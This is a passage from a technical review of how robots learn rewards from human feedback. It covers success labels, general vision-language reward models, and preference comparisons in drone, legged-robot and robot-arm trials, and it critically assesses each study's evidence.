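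Compared with the same model after training on demonstrations of the task, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful attempts per hour) at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. The final success rate was above 90% for every task except the varied laundry. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots practised without corrections, and two rounds of 300 attempts raised throughput by 50%. Boxes needed more data, with 600 attempts without help and 360 with corrections in each round. Throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.

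The robots also worked for long periods outside these tests. One made espresso for 13 hours, another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours, and others assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. No robot in the study trained on a shaped reward or on comparisons, so the results provide little evidence about how either would have done. But they show that success labels can make an already capable robot better at jobs that involve many steps, soft materials or liquids.

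### Removing a bad habit with a stricter rule

In the same study, Amin and colleagues also tested a quality goal. The policy trained on demonstrations sometimes folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down, so they laid an orange T-shirt flat in a position that often led to this mistake. They counted an attempt as a success only if the robot finished within 200 seconds with the collar centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections and no new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

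A shirt folded with its collar down is still folded, so the collar's direction is a matter of quality. People's comparisons of folds could also have taught the robot to turn the collar up, because most people would probably choose the better fold. But the stricter rule, which required the collar to face up, also defined what was good enough, and it needed neither a formula nor a reward model trained on people's choices.

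This was possible because the fault could be described in a few words, anyone could see it in the finished fold, and the original policy presumably avoided it often enough to produce some successes to learn from. The shirt, its starting position and the fault were also the same each time. Labeling probably took a small part of the total time, since 1,200 attempts could take up to 67 hours of robot time and checking a collar takes a moment. The study did not test whether a few dozen new demonstrations with the collar up would have fixed the habit with less work.

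Success labels can also include less definite judgements. For the study's reported success rates, raters judged each attempt on several measures of quality, and the researchers combined these judgements into one label. An outcome label can therefore depend on a good deal of human opinion about how well a robot did the job, which makes it less distinct from preference feedback than the names suggest.

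### Reward models meant for any task

HIL-SERL needs a new detector for every task, and RECAP needs someone to label every attempt. Several groups have tried to avoid this work with general reward models, which take a video and a written instruction and estimate how well the robot is doing. Most build on vision-language models, which are trained on many images and a lot of text. Some learn from comparisons, and where those comparisons come from matters as much as their format.

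*TOPReward* (2026) uses an existing vision-language model without training it on robot rewards. The program gives the model a video and a statement that the video shows a robot completing a certain task. It then reads off the probability that the model's next word would be "True":

$$r_t = \log p(\text{True} \mid \text{video up to step } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.8 as an arm puts a cup on a shelf, the reward rises from −2.3 to −0.2. No one ranks attempts. The reward depends on what the model learned about finished tasks from its original training data.

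Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) took a different approach in *RoboReward*, training models to rate a whole attempt from 1 to 5 for progress. Their main difficulty was a shortage of failed attempts, because most public robot recordings show people or well-trained policies succeeding. They made failures by pairing a successful video with an instruction it did not fulfil, or by cutting the video off before the task was finished. For example, a video of a robot putting an apple in a bowl becomes a failure when the instruction is changed to putting the apple on a plate. People checked the test examples, but the training did not use preference comparisons.

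The same researchers first compared kinds of reward on three simulated arm tasks. Policies learned almost as fast from a model's progress scores as from the true reward, but much more slowly from a model that predicted only success or failure. HIL-SERL did well with only success or failure as reward, perhaps because each of its success detectors learned from images of a single task and an operator kept correcting the robot. In the simulated tests, the accuracy of a reward model also correlated strongly (0.83) with the success of the policy trained on it.

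In a January 2026 test, none of 22 vision-language models was reliable across all the tasks. The researchers' own larger model trained a physical robot more successfully than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics, but less successfully than rewards from people. General-purpose models have improved quickly since then, so the gap may now be smaller.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) train on comparisons in *Robometer*. They began with progress labels, which are easy to assign when an attempt succeeds. If a robot takes ten seconds to put a cup on a shelf, a program can label the start 0, the fifth second 0.5 and the end 1. Failed attempts don't fit this scheme. A robot might lift the cup, drop it, pick it up again and run out of time, so its progress doesn't rise steadily from 0 to 1. But this attempt was still clearly worse than one that put the cup on the shelf.

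*Robometer* therefore learns to predict which of two videos better fulfils an instruction, as well as progress and success. The researchers generated the comparisons automatically from more than a million recordings of 21 kinds of robot and of people. They used three rules:

- For the same instruction, a successful attempt beats a failed one, and more progress beats less.
- A video of the requested task beats a video of a different task.
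- A video played forwards beats a version in which part of the action runs backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work.

The ordering of the videos comes from success data, partial-progress scores that accompanied some recordings, and changes that a program made to the instructions or videos, rather than from people's choices. A policy that trains on this reward model uses the predicted progress, and the comparisons help train the network that predicts it.

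According to Liang and colleagues, the model was 32% better, in relative terms, than earlier ones at separating successful attempts from poor ones. Robots trained with it succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those using the best alternative. Comparisons improved the model even when it trained only on expert demonstrations. These results are good evidence that comparisons help a model learn from failed attempts, but not evidence about human preferences. Two successful demonstrations of the same task both count as complete, so the first rule never ranks one above the other. If one robot sets a cup down softly and another bangs it on the shelf, these comparisons don't favour the softer one.

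### Rare successes and poor ones

Outcome labels work badly when a robot almost never finishes the task. If a policy succeeds once in 200 attempts, a round of 600 attempts contains only about three successes to learn from. HIL-SERL and RECAP avoid this by starting with demonstrations, and they can use corrections to get past the hardest parts. Without that help, a progress score or a person comparing two attempts could still distinguish a robot that drops a box immediately from one that folds the box but fails to stack it.

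The opposite problem arises when a task is easy to finish but hard to finish well. Suppose a rater scores the neatness of a folded shirt from 0 to 10 and passes anything above 6. Under RECAP's reward, a fold that scores 7 and takes 60 seconds gets about −3,000, while a fold that scores 9 and takes 70 seconds gets about −3,500. The less neat fold gets the higher reward because, once a fold passes, only the time it took affects the reward. Raising the pass mark to 9 would fix the ranking, but successes might then become rare. A researcher could raise it gradually as the robot improves, although each stage would need a new round of attempts and labels.

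A detector that uses only the latest images also can't distinguish a memory card that the robot eased into its slot from one it scraped along the board first, because the card looks the same either way. Raters who watch the whole attempt can mark the rough insertion as a failure, but the label won't show whether the fault was force, speed or a poor grip. Corrections have limits too. Amin and colleagues note that even expert operators who take over partway through can't correct a robot consistently or improve subtle qualities such as its overall speed.

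Comparisons can rank two attempts even when both succeed, so they are most promising for tasks that a robot can already finish but does clumsily. The value of collecting this extra information depends on how it performs against a well-chosen success rule. Torne and colleagues tested this on physical arms.

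## Trials of comparison feedback on walking and flying robots

A few research groups have used human comparisons to shape how a robot walks or flies and then run the result on hardware. In the most ambitious trials, a reward model learned from the comparisons replaces the hand-written reward. In others, the comparisons only choose settings for a controller that engineers have already built. This takes far fewer comparisons but leaves much more of the work to the engineers.

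### A drone that flies loops

Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, taught a quadrotor to fly continuous powerloops, which are vertical circles with the drone upside down at the top. They began by writing a shaped reward with three terms:

reward = 0.5 × speed along the circle − 3 × distance from the circle's plane − penalty for jittery commands

Speed earns reward only up to a cap. Below the cap, flying along the circle at 2 metres per second earns 1 per step, and drifting a third of a metre out of the plane cancels that. A filter removes the slow changes from each command, and the jitter penalty applies to what remains. No term directly measures how round or large the loop is.

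The researchers trained one set of policies on this formula. They trained others on comparisons, using a new method called REC, which has five reward networks instead of one. At each step of a clip, the program takes the average of the five outputs and their standard deviation, a measure of how much the networks disagree. For a whole clip, which lasts 1.25 seconds, it adds up the averages to get a total μ and combines the standard deviations into one figure σ. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

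$$P(1 \succ 2) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal (bell-shaped) curve. Suppose the totals are 2.0 and 1.0. The Bradley–Terry model always turns that gap into 0.73. Here the answer depends on σ. If σ is 0.5 for both clips, the probability is 0.92, and if σ is 2 for both, it is 0.64. The prediction moves towards a coin flip as the networks disagree more.

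If all five networks agreed exactly, the formula would predict that people never err, however small the gap between the clips, so the training includes a penalty that keeps the average disagreement near a fixed target. REC also adds a random bonus to the reward where the networks disagree, which encourages the drone to try manoeuvres that the answers haven't covered. Each time new answers arrive, the program tests all five networks on them and restarts the worst one from scratch.

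The table shows the best score each kind of policy reached in simulation with 1,000 comparisons, averaged over three runs. The number after ± is the standard deviation across runs.

| Source of the reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Shaped reward, no comparisons | 432.4 ± 190.8 |
| Standard preference learning | 238.9 ± 157.5 |
| With the new probability formula | 281.0 ± 187.4 |
| With the formula and the exploration bonus | 153.9 ± 174.2 |
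| With the formula, the bonus and restarts (REC) | 382.4 ± 80.8 |

REC reached 88.4% of the shaped reward's score, and standard preference learning reached 55.2%. However, a script used the shaped reward to make the choice in every comparison, and the same reward was used to score the methods, so the results show only how well each method recovers that reward.

Three runs are also very few for a task this erratic. Policies often failed to get beyond a half-flip, so one unlucky run can change an average a lot. REC and the shaped reward differ by 50 points, with a standard error of about 120, while REC and standard preference learning differ by 143 points, with a standard error of about 100. Adding the exploration bonus seems to have hurt performance until the researchers also added restarts, which may be a real interaction or luck. On a simulated two-legged walker, where runs varied much less,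 REC scored 815 and standard preference learning 719, which is better evidence that the method helps.

One further policy learned from a human annotator, who saw 1,064 pairs of simulated clips, answered "I can't tell" for 64 and gave usable answers for the other 1,000. Labelling and training together took 4 hours and 43 minutes, most of which probably went on simulation. The annotator also chose which version of the policy to fly, because this run was set up as if no score were available to choose by.

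The researchers then loaded four policies onto a 220-gram physical drone, with no further training. One came from the shaped reward, one from standard preference learning with scripted answers, and two from REC, one with scripted answers and one with human answers. All four flew continuous powerloops. This is good evidence that a policy trained on a person's comparisons can control a fast, unstable machine. The flights don't rank the four policies, since even the method with about half the shaped reward's average score produced one that flew the loop.

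The hardware trial included the shaped reward as a baseline. Merk and colleagues show the flights in long-exposure photographs and video, but they report no blind ratings of whether the human-trained flight looked better. The trial also had no motion-imitation baseline, although a recording of a skilled pilot's powerloop might have provided one.

### What 60.7% agreement means

In the human run, the researchers compared the annotator's choice for each of the 1,000 pairs with the choice implied by the shaped reward.

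| | Person chose clip 1 | Person chose clip 2 | Person called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula favours clip 1 | 323 | 167 | 37 |
| Formula favours clip 2 | 196 | 238 | 39 |

Without the 76 ties, 924 pairs remain. The person and the formula agreed on 323 + 238 = 561 of them, or 60.7%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

Merk and colleagues conclude that the formula misses much of what people value in a manoeuvre. They argue that observers judge a loop as a whole, by its smoothness, timing and visual impression, which are hard to express as a reward for each step. They also point out that the annotator had designed the shaped reward, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the disagreement.

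The annotator's inconsistency could still explain the disagreements with the formula. Suppose the annotator wanted exactly what the formula rewards and disagreed with it only through slips or guesses. If they were certain about 21% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, for example, they would agree with the formula on 60.7%. Shown the same pairs again, they would repeat only about 61% of their answers, and no other pattern of random errors would give a higher figure. If the annotator had repeated 90% of their answers, random error could not be the main cause. The study didn't measure how often the annotator repeated an answer, and it had no second annotator.

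The choice of pairs probably lowered the agreement too. The program selected many pairs because the five networks disagreed about them, and such pairs are likely to be hard to judge. Early in training, many pairs may also show two failed flips. Agreement on pairs of finished loops would be more relevant to the choice of reward, and could be much higher or lower than 60.7%.

Some of the disagreement may also have arisen because the annotator couldn't see errors that the formula correctly penalised. The formula gives the most weight to distance from the plane of the circle. If the camera faced the loop side-on, a drift out of the plane would move the drone towards or away from the camera, and movement in that direction is the hardest to notice. In an earlier version of the paper, Merk and colleagues note that judgements depend on the camera angle and that annotators can't directly perceive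 rotation rates, thrust commands or energy use. They warn that the resulting policy may look impressive but be poor by an engineer's standards.

Even if the disagreement is entirely about taste, it concerns one formula with three terms. An engineer writes a shaped reward to get a policy flying, and it can do that well without ranking short clips as a viewer would. The annotator who disagreed with the formula 363 times could have looked for a pattern in those pairs and added a term for roundness or timing. The 60.7% figure is fairly strong evidence that this reward differed from this annotator's answers, but weak evidence that hand-engineered rewards in general can't match human judgement.

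The researchers also trained a vertical figure-eight, made of two joined powerloops, from human comparisons alone. The policy flew the manoeuvre on the physical drone without any change to the method's settings. This better demonstrates the practical appeal of comparisons, because nobody had to work out a new reward formula. An engineer could probably have written one, perhaps by rewarding motion around an upper circle in one direction and a lower circle in the other. The researchers did not test a policy trained on such a formula, so the result shows that comparisons can be enough, but not that they saved time or produced a better flight. Merk and colleagues suggest that non-experts could specify new skills this way, but they describe no trial with non-experts.

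### Choosing how a four-legged robot moves

*DAPPER* also used comparisons to train a whole walking policy, which the researchers then ran on a physical four-legged robot. Gaits from a single policy tend to resemble each other because each round of training only adjusts the existing policy, so Kadokawa and colleagues start a new policy after each round of answers to give people more varied gaits to compare. The training reward gives a weight of 0.4 to the learned preferences and 0.6 to a second network's estimate of how easily a person could judge the new gait against earlier ones. Their main result is that this takes fewer answers than earlier preference methods, but it does not show whether comparisons work better than a written reward.

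Users probably won't answer hundreds of questions to make a robot look playful. In *Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning*, Clark, Hejna and Sadigh reduced the task to ranking four gaits of Pupper, a small four-legged robot with three joints per leg. Before involving users, they trained a single policy in simulation that takes five numbers as input: a speed, a body pitch, and one number each for trotting, pacing and bounding. They used a written reward to train the policy to follow these inputs.

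The user then describes a behaviour, such as "happy", and GPT-4 suggests several sets of numbers that might match it. The robot performs each one, and the user ranks them. A program finds the five numbers that best fit the ranking under the Bradley–Terry model, and the existing policy runs with those numbers. This requires no further reinforcement learning, so the robot can change its gait straight away.

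A ranking of four gaits implies six pairwise comparisons and carries at most 4.6 bits of information. To get more training data, the program cuts each recording into overlapping segments and assumes that the user's preference holds for every pair of segments. The extra pairs add no new information about the user's preferences. The method works with so few answers because the language model's suggestions are already close and only five numbers remain to be set.

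Clark and colleagues first tested it on five emotions: happy, sad, scared, angry and excited. An expert chose the target numbers for each emotion, and a script ranked the candidates by how closely they matched those targets. The average squared error was 0.22 with the language model's candidates, 0.46 with random candidates, and 0.82 when the language model set the numbers without any ranking. Eleven people then watched videos of the gaits and rated how well each one matched its emotion on a scale from 1 to 7.

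In a second study, five people each described two behaviours of their own choosing, such as fearful or playful. They ranked the candidates themselves and rated the final gaits. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| How the five numbers were chosen | Eleven viewers, set emotions | Five users, own descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Language model's candidates, then a ranking | 5.46 | 5.5 |
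| Random candidates, then a ranking | 4.44 | 4.0 |
| Language model alone | 4.33 | 3.9 |
| Language model, with corrections in words | – | 4.2 |
| Language model ranks its own candidates | 3.90 | – |

Viewers preferred the combined method to its rivals 76% of the time in the first study, and users preferred it 77% of the time in the second. Both studies asked people to judge the finished movement, which the drone trial did not. In the second study, the judges were the same people who had given the feedback. That is reasonable when the goal is to please a particular user, but people who have just ranked gaits may be inclined to favour the result. The size of the advantage is also uncertain, given five people and ten behaviours.

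Correcting the language model in words barely raised the rating, from 3.9 to 4.2. This supports the idea that people can recognise the gait they want more easily than they can describe it. Ranking four options also takes little effort, and the second study took about 20 minutes in total.

Neither study included a gait tuned by an expert or a motion-imitation reward. The first study had the expert's target numbers, but the viewers didn't rate gaits produced from them. It also didn't compare ranking with direct controls. When the policy runs, the program keeps only the highest of the three gait numbers, so the user is choosing one of three gaits, a speed and a pitch. Three buttons and two sliders would control all of these directly, and a user might find a playful trot that way in a minute or two. Ranking would have a clearer advantage with more settings, or with settings whose effects are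 hard to predict, but Clark and colleagues expect their method to need more answers if more numbers are added.

### Tuning a two-legged gait on the robot itself

In *Preference-Based Learning for User-Guided HZD Gait Generation on Bipedal Walking Robots* (Tucker, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues, 2020), every comparison was between gaits that a physical robot had just performed, whereas the drone's annotator compared simulated clips. The robot, AMBER-3M, is about 1.4 metres tall, moves only forwards and backwards, and walks on a treadmill.

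An optimisation program uses a mathematical model of the robot to calculate joint movements that should produce stable walking. It searches for movements with a low cost of transport, within limits that an engineer normally adjusts by hand over many trials. Tucker and colleagues used comparisons to set five of these limits: walking speed, step length, how high the foot rises, when in the step it must reach that height, and how fast it comes down. This is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, since no policy learns by trial and error.

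The allowed values give 7,840 combinations. Identifying one takes at least 13 perfect yes-or-no answers, which explains why a few dozen comparisons on hardware could be enough. The program estimates how good each combination is and how uncertain that estimate is. In each round, it considers the combinations on a random line through the best one so far, plus all those already tried, and picks two promising ones. The robot walks with both, and an operator says which is better. The researchers chose two gaits per round because operators had trouble remembering the details of more.

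Operators judged the gaits by five criteria, in order of priority. The robot had to walk, cope with changes in treadmill speed, withstand pushes, avoid harsh noises such as a foot slamming down, and look good. An engineer could write a score for all but the last, which is purely a matter of taste. But measuring resistance to pushes would require a standard push and repeated trials, whereas an operator can shove the robot and form an opinion within seconds.

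Tucker and colleagues ran 30 rounds with rigid feet on the robot. The gait that the program ranked highest had a cost of transport of 0.26, compared with 0.95 for a middle-ranked gait and 0.74 for the lowest-ranked. They then fitted springs to the feet and deliberately left the springs out of the mathematical model. The robot could not walk with many of the early gaits. After 50 rounds, it walked robustly, and the cost of transport was 0.33 for the best gait and 1.16 for the worst.

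The second experiment is more informative because the model was wrong in a way the optimisation program couldn't detect, and a person watching the robot supplied the missing information. Testing the gaits involved no simulator, so doubts about simulation-to-real transfer don't apply.

The researchers suggest that operators could perceive efficiency without measuring it. They may be right, but the optimisation program was already minimising cost of transport in its model, and with rigid feet, the middle gait used more energy than the worst one. Another possible explanation is that a gait wastes less energy when it tracks its planned movements more closely.

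The study has no hand-tuned gait as a baseline. Tucker and colleagues say that their approach takes much less time than tuning by hand, but they give no measured time for either. The operator who chose between the gaits also judged the outcome, though measurements of how regularly the joints moved supported that judgment. The trial shows that comparisons can replace an engineer's adjustments to five numbers, but not whether an experienced engineer would have found a better gait in the same 50 rounds.

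There was no motion-imitation baseline either. Recordings of people would be hard to use with AMBER-3M because its body is so simple, but for a humanoid they are a more realistic alternative to comparison feedback. In *Predictive Style Matching* (2026), a network trained on recordings of people walking predicts 17 upper-body joint angles and several gait features. Rewards for matching those predictions, added to an ordinary walking reward, produced human-like walking on a physical Unitree G1 without any comparisons.

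The same tuning approach works for controllers. In *Learning Controller Gains on Bipedal Walking Robots via User Preferences*, Csomay-Shanklin, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used comparisons to set gains, the numbers that determine how strongly a controller reacts to errors. They obtained stable walking on an AMBER robot and on Cassie, a two-legged robot that can also fall sideways.

### When a language model gives the answers

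Jian, Wei and colleagues, in *LAPP*, removed the person from the loop. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reads the recorded speeds, angles and foot contacts of two short clips and picks the better one. A reward model learns from these choices, and the policy trains on

reward = written reward + β × learned reward

with β set to 1 for most tasks. A full training run costs about three dollars in language-model fees. The comparisons add to a written reward here and never replace it. The instructions to the language model also include much of what an engineer would put in a formula, such as keeping the body near a height of 0.34 metres and avoiding sideways motion.

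On a physical Unitree Go2, the policies trotted or bounded as instructed and climbed stairs 17 centimetres high. Policies trained for just as long on the written reward alone, or on a reward written by *Eureka*, often stumbled and fell on the stairs. Both are sensible baselines, but training every method for the same length favours whichever learns fastest. The paper does not report the number of falls.

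Jian and colleagues tested style in simulation and scored it with a formula. In bounding, the two front feet should land together, and so should the two back feet, so they counted how often the feet in each pair were out of step. LAPP made the fewest errors, but an engineer could subtract the same count from the written reward. In a test of step frequency, the policy trained on the written reward took 2.78 steps per second whether the instruction was to step fast or slowly, because its reward was the same for both. LAPP took 4.54 steps per second for the fast instruction and 1.67 for the slow one. *Eureka* is the fairer comparison because it did receive the instructions, and its rates were 3.06 and 2.38.

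Jian and colleagues make their boldest claim about a backflip, which they say rewards written by people or language models cannot produce. Their simulated Go2 turned a full 360 degrees and landed. With the same preparation, the robot turned 49 degrees with the hand-written reward alone and 53 with *Eureka*'s reward. To prepare the robot, the researchers first trained it to jump, started some attempts with it already in the air, and made it lighter during training, although they restored its true weight for the test. They also raised β to 50 and kept a hand-written backflip reward in the total reward.

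The LAPP paper cites earlier work in which engineers trained a four-legged robot to do a backflip by dividing the movement into five stages and writing a reward for each. Hand-engineered rewards can therefore produce a backflip, though with more expert effort. LAPP's result supports only the narrower claim that learned feedback succeeded where one particular unstaged reward failed.

Some of LAPP's advantage in that comparison may come from giving the reward a memory, which an engineer can also do. A backflip depends on what the robot has just done, and LAPP's reward model used the last eight steps as input. A version that used only the current step reached just 57 degrees. The backflip was tested only in simulation, and the hardware tests covered only gaits and stairs.

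*MAPL* later tested LAPP's labels without the written reward, and simulated Go2 robots trained on those labels alone failed to learn useful walking. The language model's overall choices matched the ranking from an expert's walking reward on 68% of pairs. When *MAPL* instead asked the model separately about speed, stability and smoothness, and took a majority vote over repeated questions, its choices matched the corresponding parts of the expert reward on 88%, 76% and 98% of pairs. Policies trained on these separate judgements followed speed commands at least as well as policies trained on the expert's ten-term reward. Engineers still chose the weight of each judgement, and they gave smoothness more weight on stairs than on flat ground.

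*MAPL* treats the 68% agreement with the formula as the labeller's accuracy, so it counts every disagreement as the language model's mistake. The drone study instead uses its 60.7% agreement to judge the formula, and counts disagreements as the engineer's errors. The rate of agreement can't show whether the labeller or the formula is wrong. Finding out would require independent viewers to compare the finished flights or gaits without knowing which reward had trained them.

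## Trials of comparison feedback on robot arms

Anyone can check whether a robot arm has put toast on a plate, while opinions on whether a gait looks right vary between viewers. Trials on arms can therefore test comparison feedback against success labels, the usual reward for arms that learn on hardware. In the most direct test so far, asking people which of two attempts was better overall worked no better than copying successful attempts. Asking about several qualities separately roughly doubled the success rate.

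### Judging one quality at a time

Torne and colleagues ran that test on a Franka arm. To illustrate the problem with overall judgements, they give the example of a robot that moves toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt, the robot picks up the toast with its gripper fingers, which is unhygienic. In another, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Neither attempt is obviously better, and if people answer similar pairs differently, the reward model is trained on contradictory data.

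In freeform preference learning, a person watches two complete attempts side by side and picks the better one for each of several named qualities, or calls them equal. One reward model scores attempts on every quality. It is a vision-language model that receives the video and a question such as "What is the score for speed?", so labels with similar meanings, such as "fast" and "efficient", can reinforce each other. The training loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with one term for each quality:

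$$L = \sum_k \log\Big(1 + e^{-\left[r(\tau_k^{+}\mid l_k)\; -\; r(\tau_k^{-}\mid l_k)\right]}\Big)$$

Here *l*ₖ is the name of a quality, τₖ⁺ is the attempt the person preferred on that quality, τₖ⁻ is the other attempt, and *r* is the reward model's total for an attempt. The program drops ties.

Suppose a person prefers the spatula attempt for hygiene and the other attempt for plating. If the reward model scores the spatula attempt 1 point higher for hygiene, the hygiene loss term is 0.31. If it scores the spatula attempt half a point higher for plating, the plating loss term is 0.97, so training mostly corrects the plating scores. A single overall answer would have raised the total score for one attempt without distinguishing what that attempt did well from what it did badly.

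The researchers could have added the scores together and trained on the sum. Instead, they give the policy all the scores as text and train it to reproduce the recorded actions:

$$L_{\text{policy}} = -\sum_t \log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t,\; l_1\!: R_1,\; \dots,\; l_K\!: R_K\big)$$

where *a*ₜ is the recorded action, *s*ₜ is what the robot sensed, and *R*ₖ is the score of the whole attempt on quality *k*. The policy learns from good and bad attempts alike, because each comes with its scores. When the robot later works on its own, the operator asks for high ones. The program expresses scores in standard deviations, so "Fast: 1.2" requests an attempt that scores 1.2 standard deviations above the average for speed. RECAP also gives the policy its labels as text, but it labels short stretches of action instead of whole attempts.

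With this arrangement, the engineer does not have to decide before training how to weigh speed against care. Someone still has to choose which scores to request, which Torne and colleagues list as a limitation.

### A 38-point gain on four tasks

The arm had to set a table with two plates, a cup and cutlery, move toast to a plate, fold a pair of shorts three times, and put a cube in a requested bowl. Each method had 20 attempts at each task. The table lists the success rates.

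| How the policy learned | Table | Toast | Shorts | Cube | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying demonstrations | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Copying demonstrations and successful attempts | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 64% | 0% | 25% | 43% | 33% |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
| Comparisons on named qualities | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

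Named qualities average 38 percentage points more than the next best method. The cube task inflates this gap, because the other methods could not be told which bowl to use and did about as well as choosing among the three at random. A policy that accepted the instruction "put the cube in the orange bowl" might have succeeded without comparisons. On the other three tasks, named qualities still lead by a wide margin, averaging 73% against 40% for copying successes.

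The evidence is strongest for the toast task, where the robot succeeded 14 times with named qualities, 6 times after copying successful attempts, and at most twice with overall comparisons. On the shorts task, the two best methods succeeded 11 and 6 times, a gap that luck could plausibly explain. The standard errors for table setting are too small for 20 pass-or-fail attempts, so those figures probably include partial credit.

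Judging named qualities worked better than judging attempts overall, and the advantage did not come from using more human time. People judged 295 pairs of toast attempts on several qualities each, while the larger set of overall comparisons for that task contained 1,492 pairs. Each judgement of a named quality took a little over half as long as an overall judgement, because people judged several qualities from one viewing.

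People chose the qualities themselves only in the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. For the other three tasks, the researchers supplied the list, which included formality for the table setting and wrinkles for the shorts. Drawing up such a list is part of reward design, although much easier than writing a formula for formality. As the robot got better at folding, people shifted from judging whether it had made each fold to judging wrinkles and alignment.

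The robots that copied successes learned to put the plates and cutlery in the right places but often dropped the plates. Torne and colleagues explain that they counted imperfect attempts as successes because perfect ones alone would have left too little to learn from, and that this reinforced the rough handling. This is good evidence that named qualities help with long tasks where care matters. However, copying successes is one of the weaker ways to use success labels. The study tested the stronger, RECAP-style method only in simulation and did not train any policy on a shaped reward.

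### Two advantages in simulation

The simulated tests help show where the gain comes from. In one task, the robot had to put two objects into the correct boxes in the correct order without dropping them. In the other, it had to put a nut on the right-hand peg quickly. The demonstrations for the peg task included fast and slow placements on the left peg but only slow ones on the right. The columns below give the success rate and then throughput, which also accounts for speed.

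| Feedback and how the policy used it | Rearranging objects | Two pegs |
|---|---|---|
| Success labels, RECAP-style | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Overall comparisons, requested as one score | 0.73–0.79 | 0.67–0.73 |
| Named qualities, averaged to weight imitation | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Named qualities, requested as separate scores | 0.84 | 1.19 |

Few of the robot's recorded attempts to rearrange objects succeeded completely, so success labels provided little information, but comparisons could still rank one failure above another. Comparing attempts overall provided most of this benefit. Naming specific qualities to compare added at most 11 points, with standard errors of 4 to 9 points.

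On the peg task, by contrast, overall comparisons brought no improvement over the policies trained on success labels, which already placed the nut correctly about nine times in ten. With separate scores, the operator could request "right peg" and "fast" together, and the policy combined them even though no demonstration had. It took 253 steps on average, compared with more than 390 for the policies trained on overall comparisons.

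A timer and the position of the nut could have supplied both of those scores. The advantage on the pegs therefore comes from keeping the scores separate, and people's judgement may have had little to do with it. An engineer could give several written rewards to the same kind of policy, but Torne and colleagues did not test this. They also did not test a dense written reward for rearranging objects, which a simulator could calculate from their positions and the number of drops.

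The policies in the third and fourth rows use the same kind of reward model, but success at rearranging is 0.18 in the third row and 0.84 in the fourth because the policies use the scores differently. The RECAP-style policy in the first row also received a number for each step instead of a score for the whole attempt, so some of its disadvantage may come from that difference and not from the success labels.

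### Ratings of a peeled apple

Peeling fruit with a knife suits human feedback because a robot can remove the skin and still do it badly. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) first trained a Kinova arm by imitation, using 150 demonstrated strokes on apples and 200 on potatoes. They then refined the policies using one expert's ratings of quality rather than comparisons. The expert put the peel's thickness into one of six categories for every half second of a stroke and scored the whole stroke from 0 to 9, where 9 meant a long, thin peel.

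Engineers set the mapping from rating to reward. On an apple, peel of the right thickness earns 1, slightly thick peel earns 0.8 and excessively thick peel earns 0. On a potato, slightly thick peel earns only 0.5. Unless the thickness value is below 0.1, in which case it counts alone, the reward is

reward = α × thickness value + (1 − α) × overall value

with α set to 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. An overall score of 8 has a value of 0.9. A slightly thick stretch of a stroke with that score therefore earns 0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.815 on an apple and 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6 on a potato.

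This method resembles a hand-engineered reward, with a person in place of a sensor. The engineers still write the formula that weighs thickness against the look of the whole peel. Unlike comparisons, ratings can show whether a peel is good enough, but the rater has to apply the same standard to hundreds of strokes.

The researchers trained a reward model to predict the combined reward. On strokes held back from training, it ranked more than 90% of pairs in the same order as the expert's labels. They then froze the original policy and trained a small network to correct its commands, using the existing demonstrations and giving more weight to moments the reward model scored highly. The robot did not practice further, so refinement mostly meant copying the better parts of the demonstrations more closely.

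The table shows success rates over five trials each, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets, followed by the average score out of 9. A score above 3 counted as a success.

| Training | Apple | Potato |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 60% (23–88); 3.8 | 80% (38–96); 5.9 |
| Refined with both kinds of rating | 100% (57–100); 7.1 | 100% (57–100); 7.3 |
| Refined with thickness ratings only | 40% (12–77); 3.8 | 60% (23–88); 4.0 |
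| Refined with overall ratings only | 0% (0–43); 1.4 | 60% (23–88); 4.4 |

The intervals for imitation and full refinement overlap for both foods, and success on potatoes differs by only one trial. The rise in average scores is more persuasive, especially for apples. But a person assigned those scores on the same scale used to train the policy, and the paper does not describe blind scoring.

Refinement with only one kind of rating had a lower success rate than no refinement in every case. With five trials, that could be partly chance, but other variants also did badly. A standard method that trained a critic on the same learned reward never succeeded on either food. The gain therefore depends heavily on how the policy uses the ratings. The study did not test a correction network trained without ratings, which would have shown how much the extra network contributed by itself.

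Trials with reusable objects are easier to repeat in large numbers than trials that use up food. *PreferenceFlow* (2026), which learns preferences from human interventions, tests each method 50 times on each of four plug-insertion tasks with a Franka arm.

### Stretching a small number of answers

In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, an early study to include a trial on a physical arm, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) mainly sought to reduce the number of comparisons needed. They trained a reward model on comparisons from earlier tasks and then adapted it to a new one. They reasoned that a model trained on opening windows and drawers should need fewer comparisons to learn about opening doors. In simulation, this cut the number of comparisons by a factor of about 20.

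In the hardware test, a Franka arm had to reach a target point or push a block to one. The policies got information about the target only through the learned reward. The researchers first trained the reward model on hundreds of thousands of scripted comparisons for other target points, then gave it 200 more comparisons for reaching and 2,000 more for pushing. They trained the policies in simulation before loading them onto the arm.

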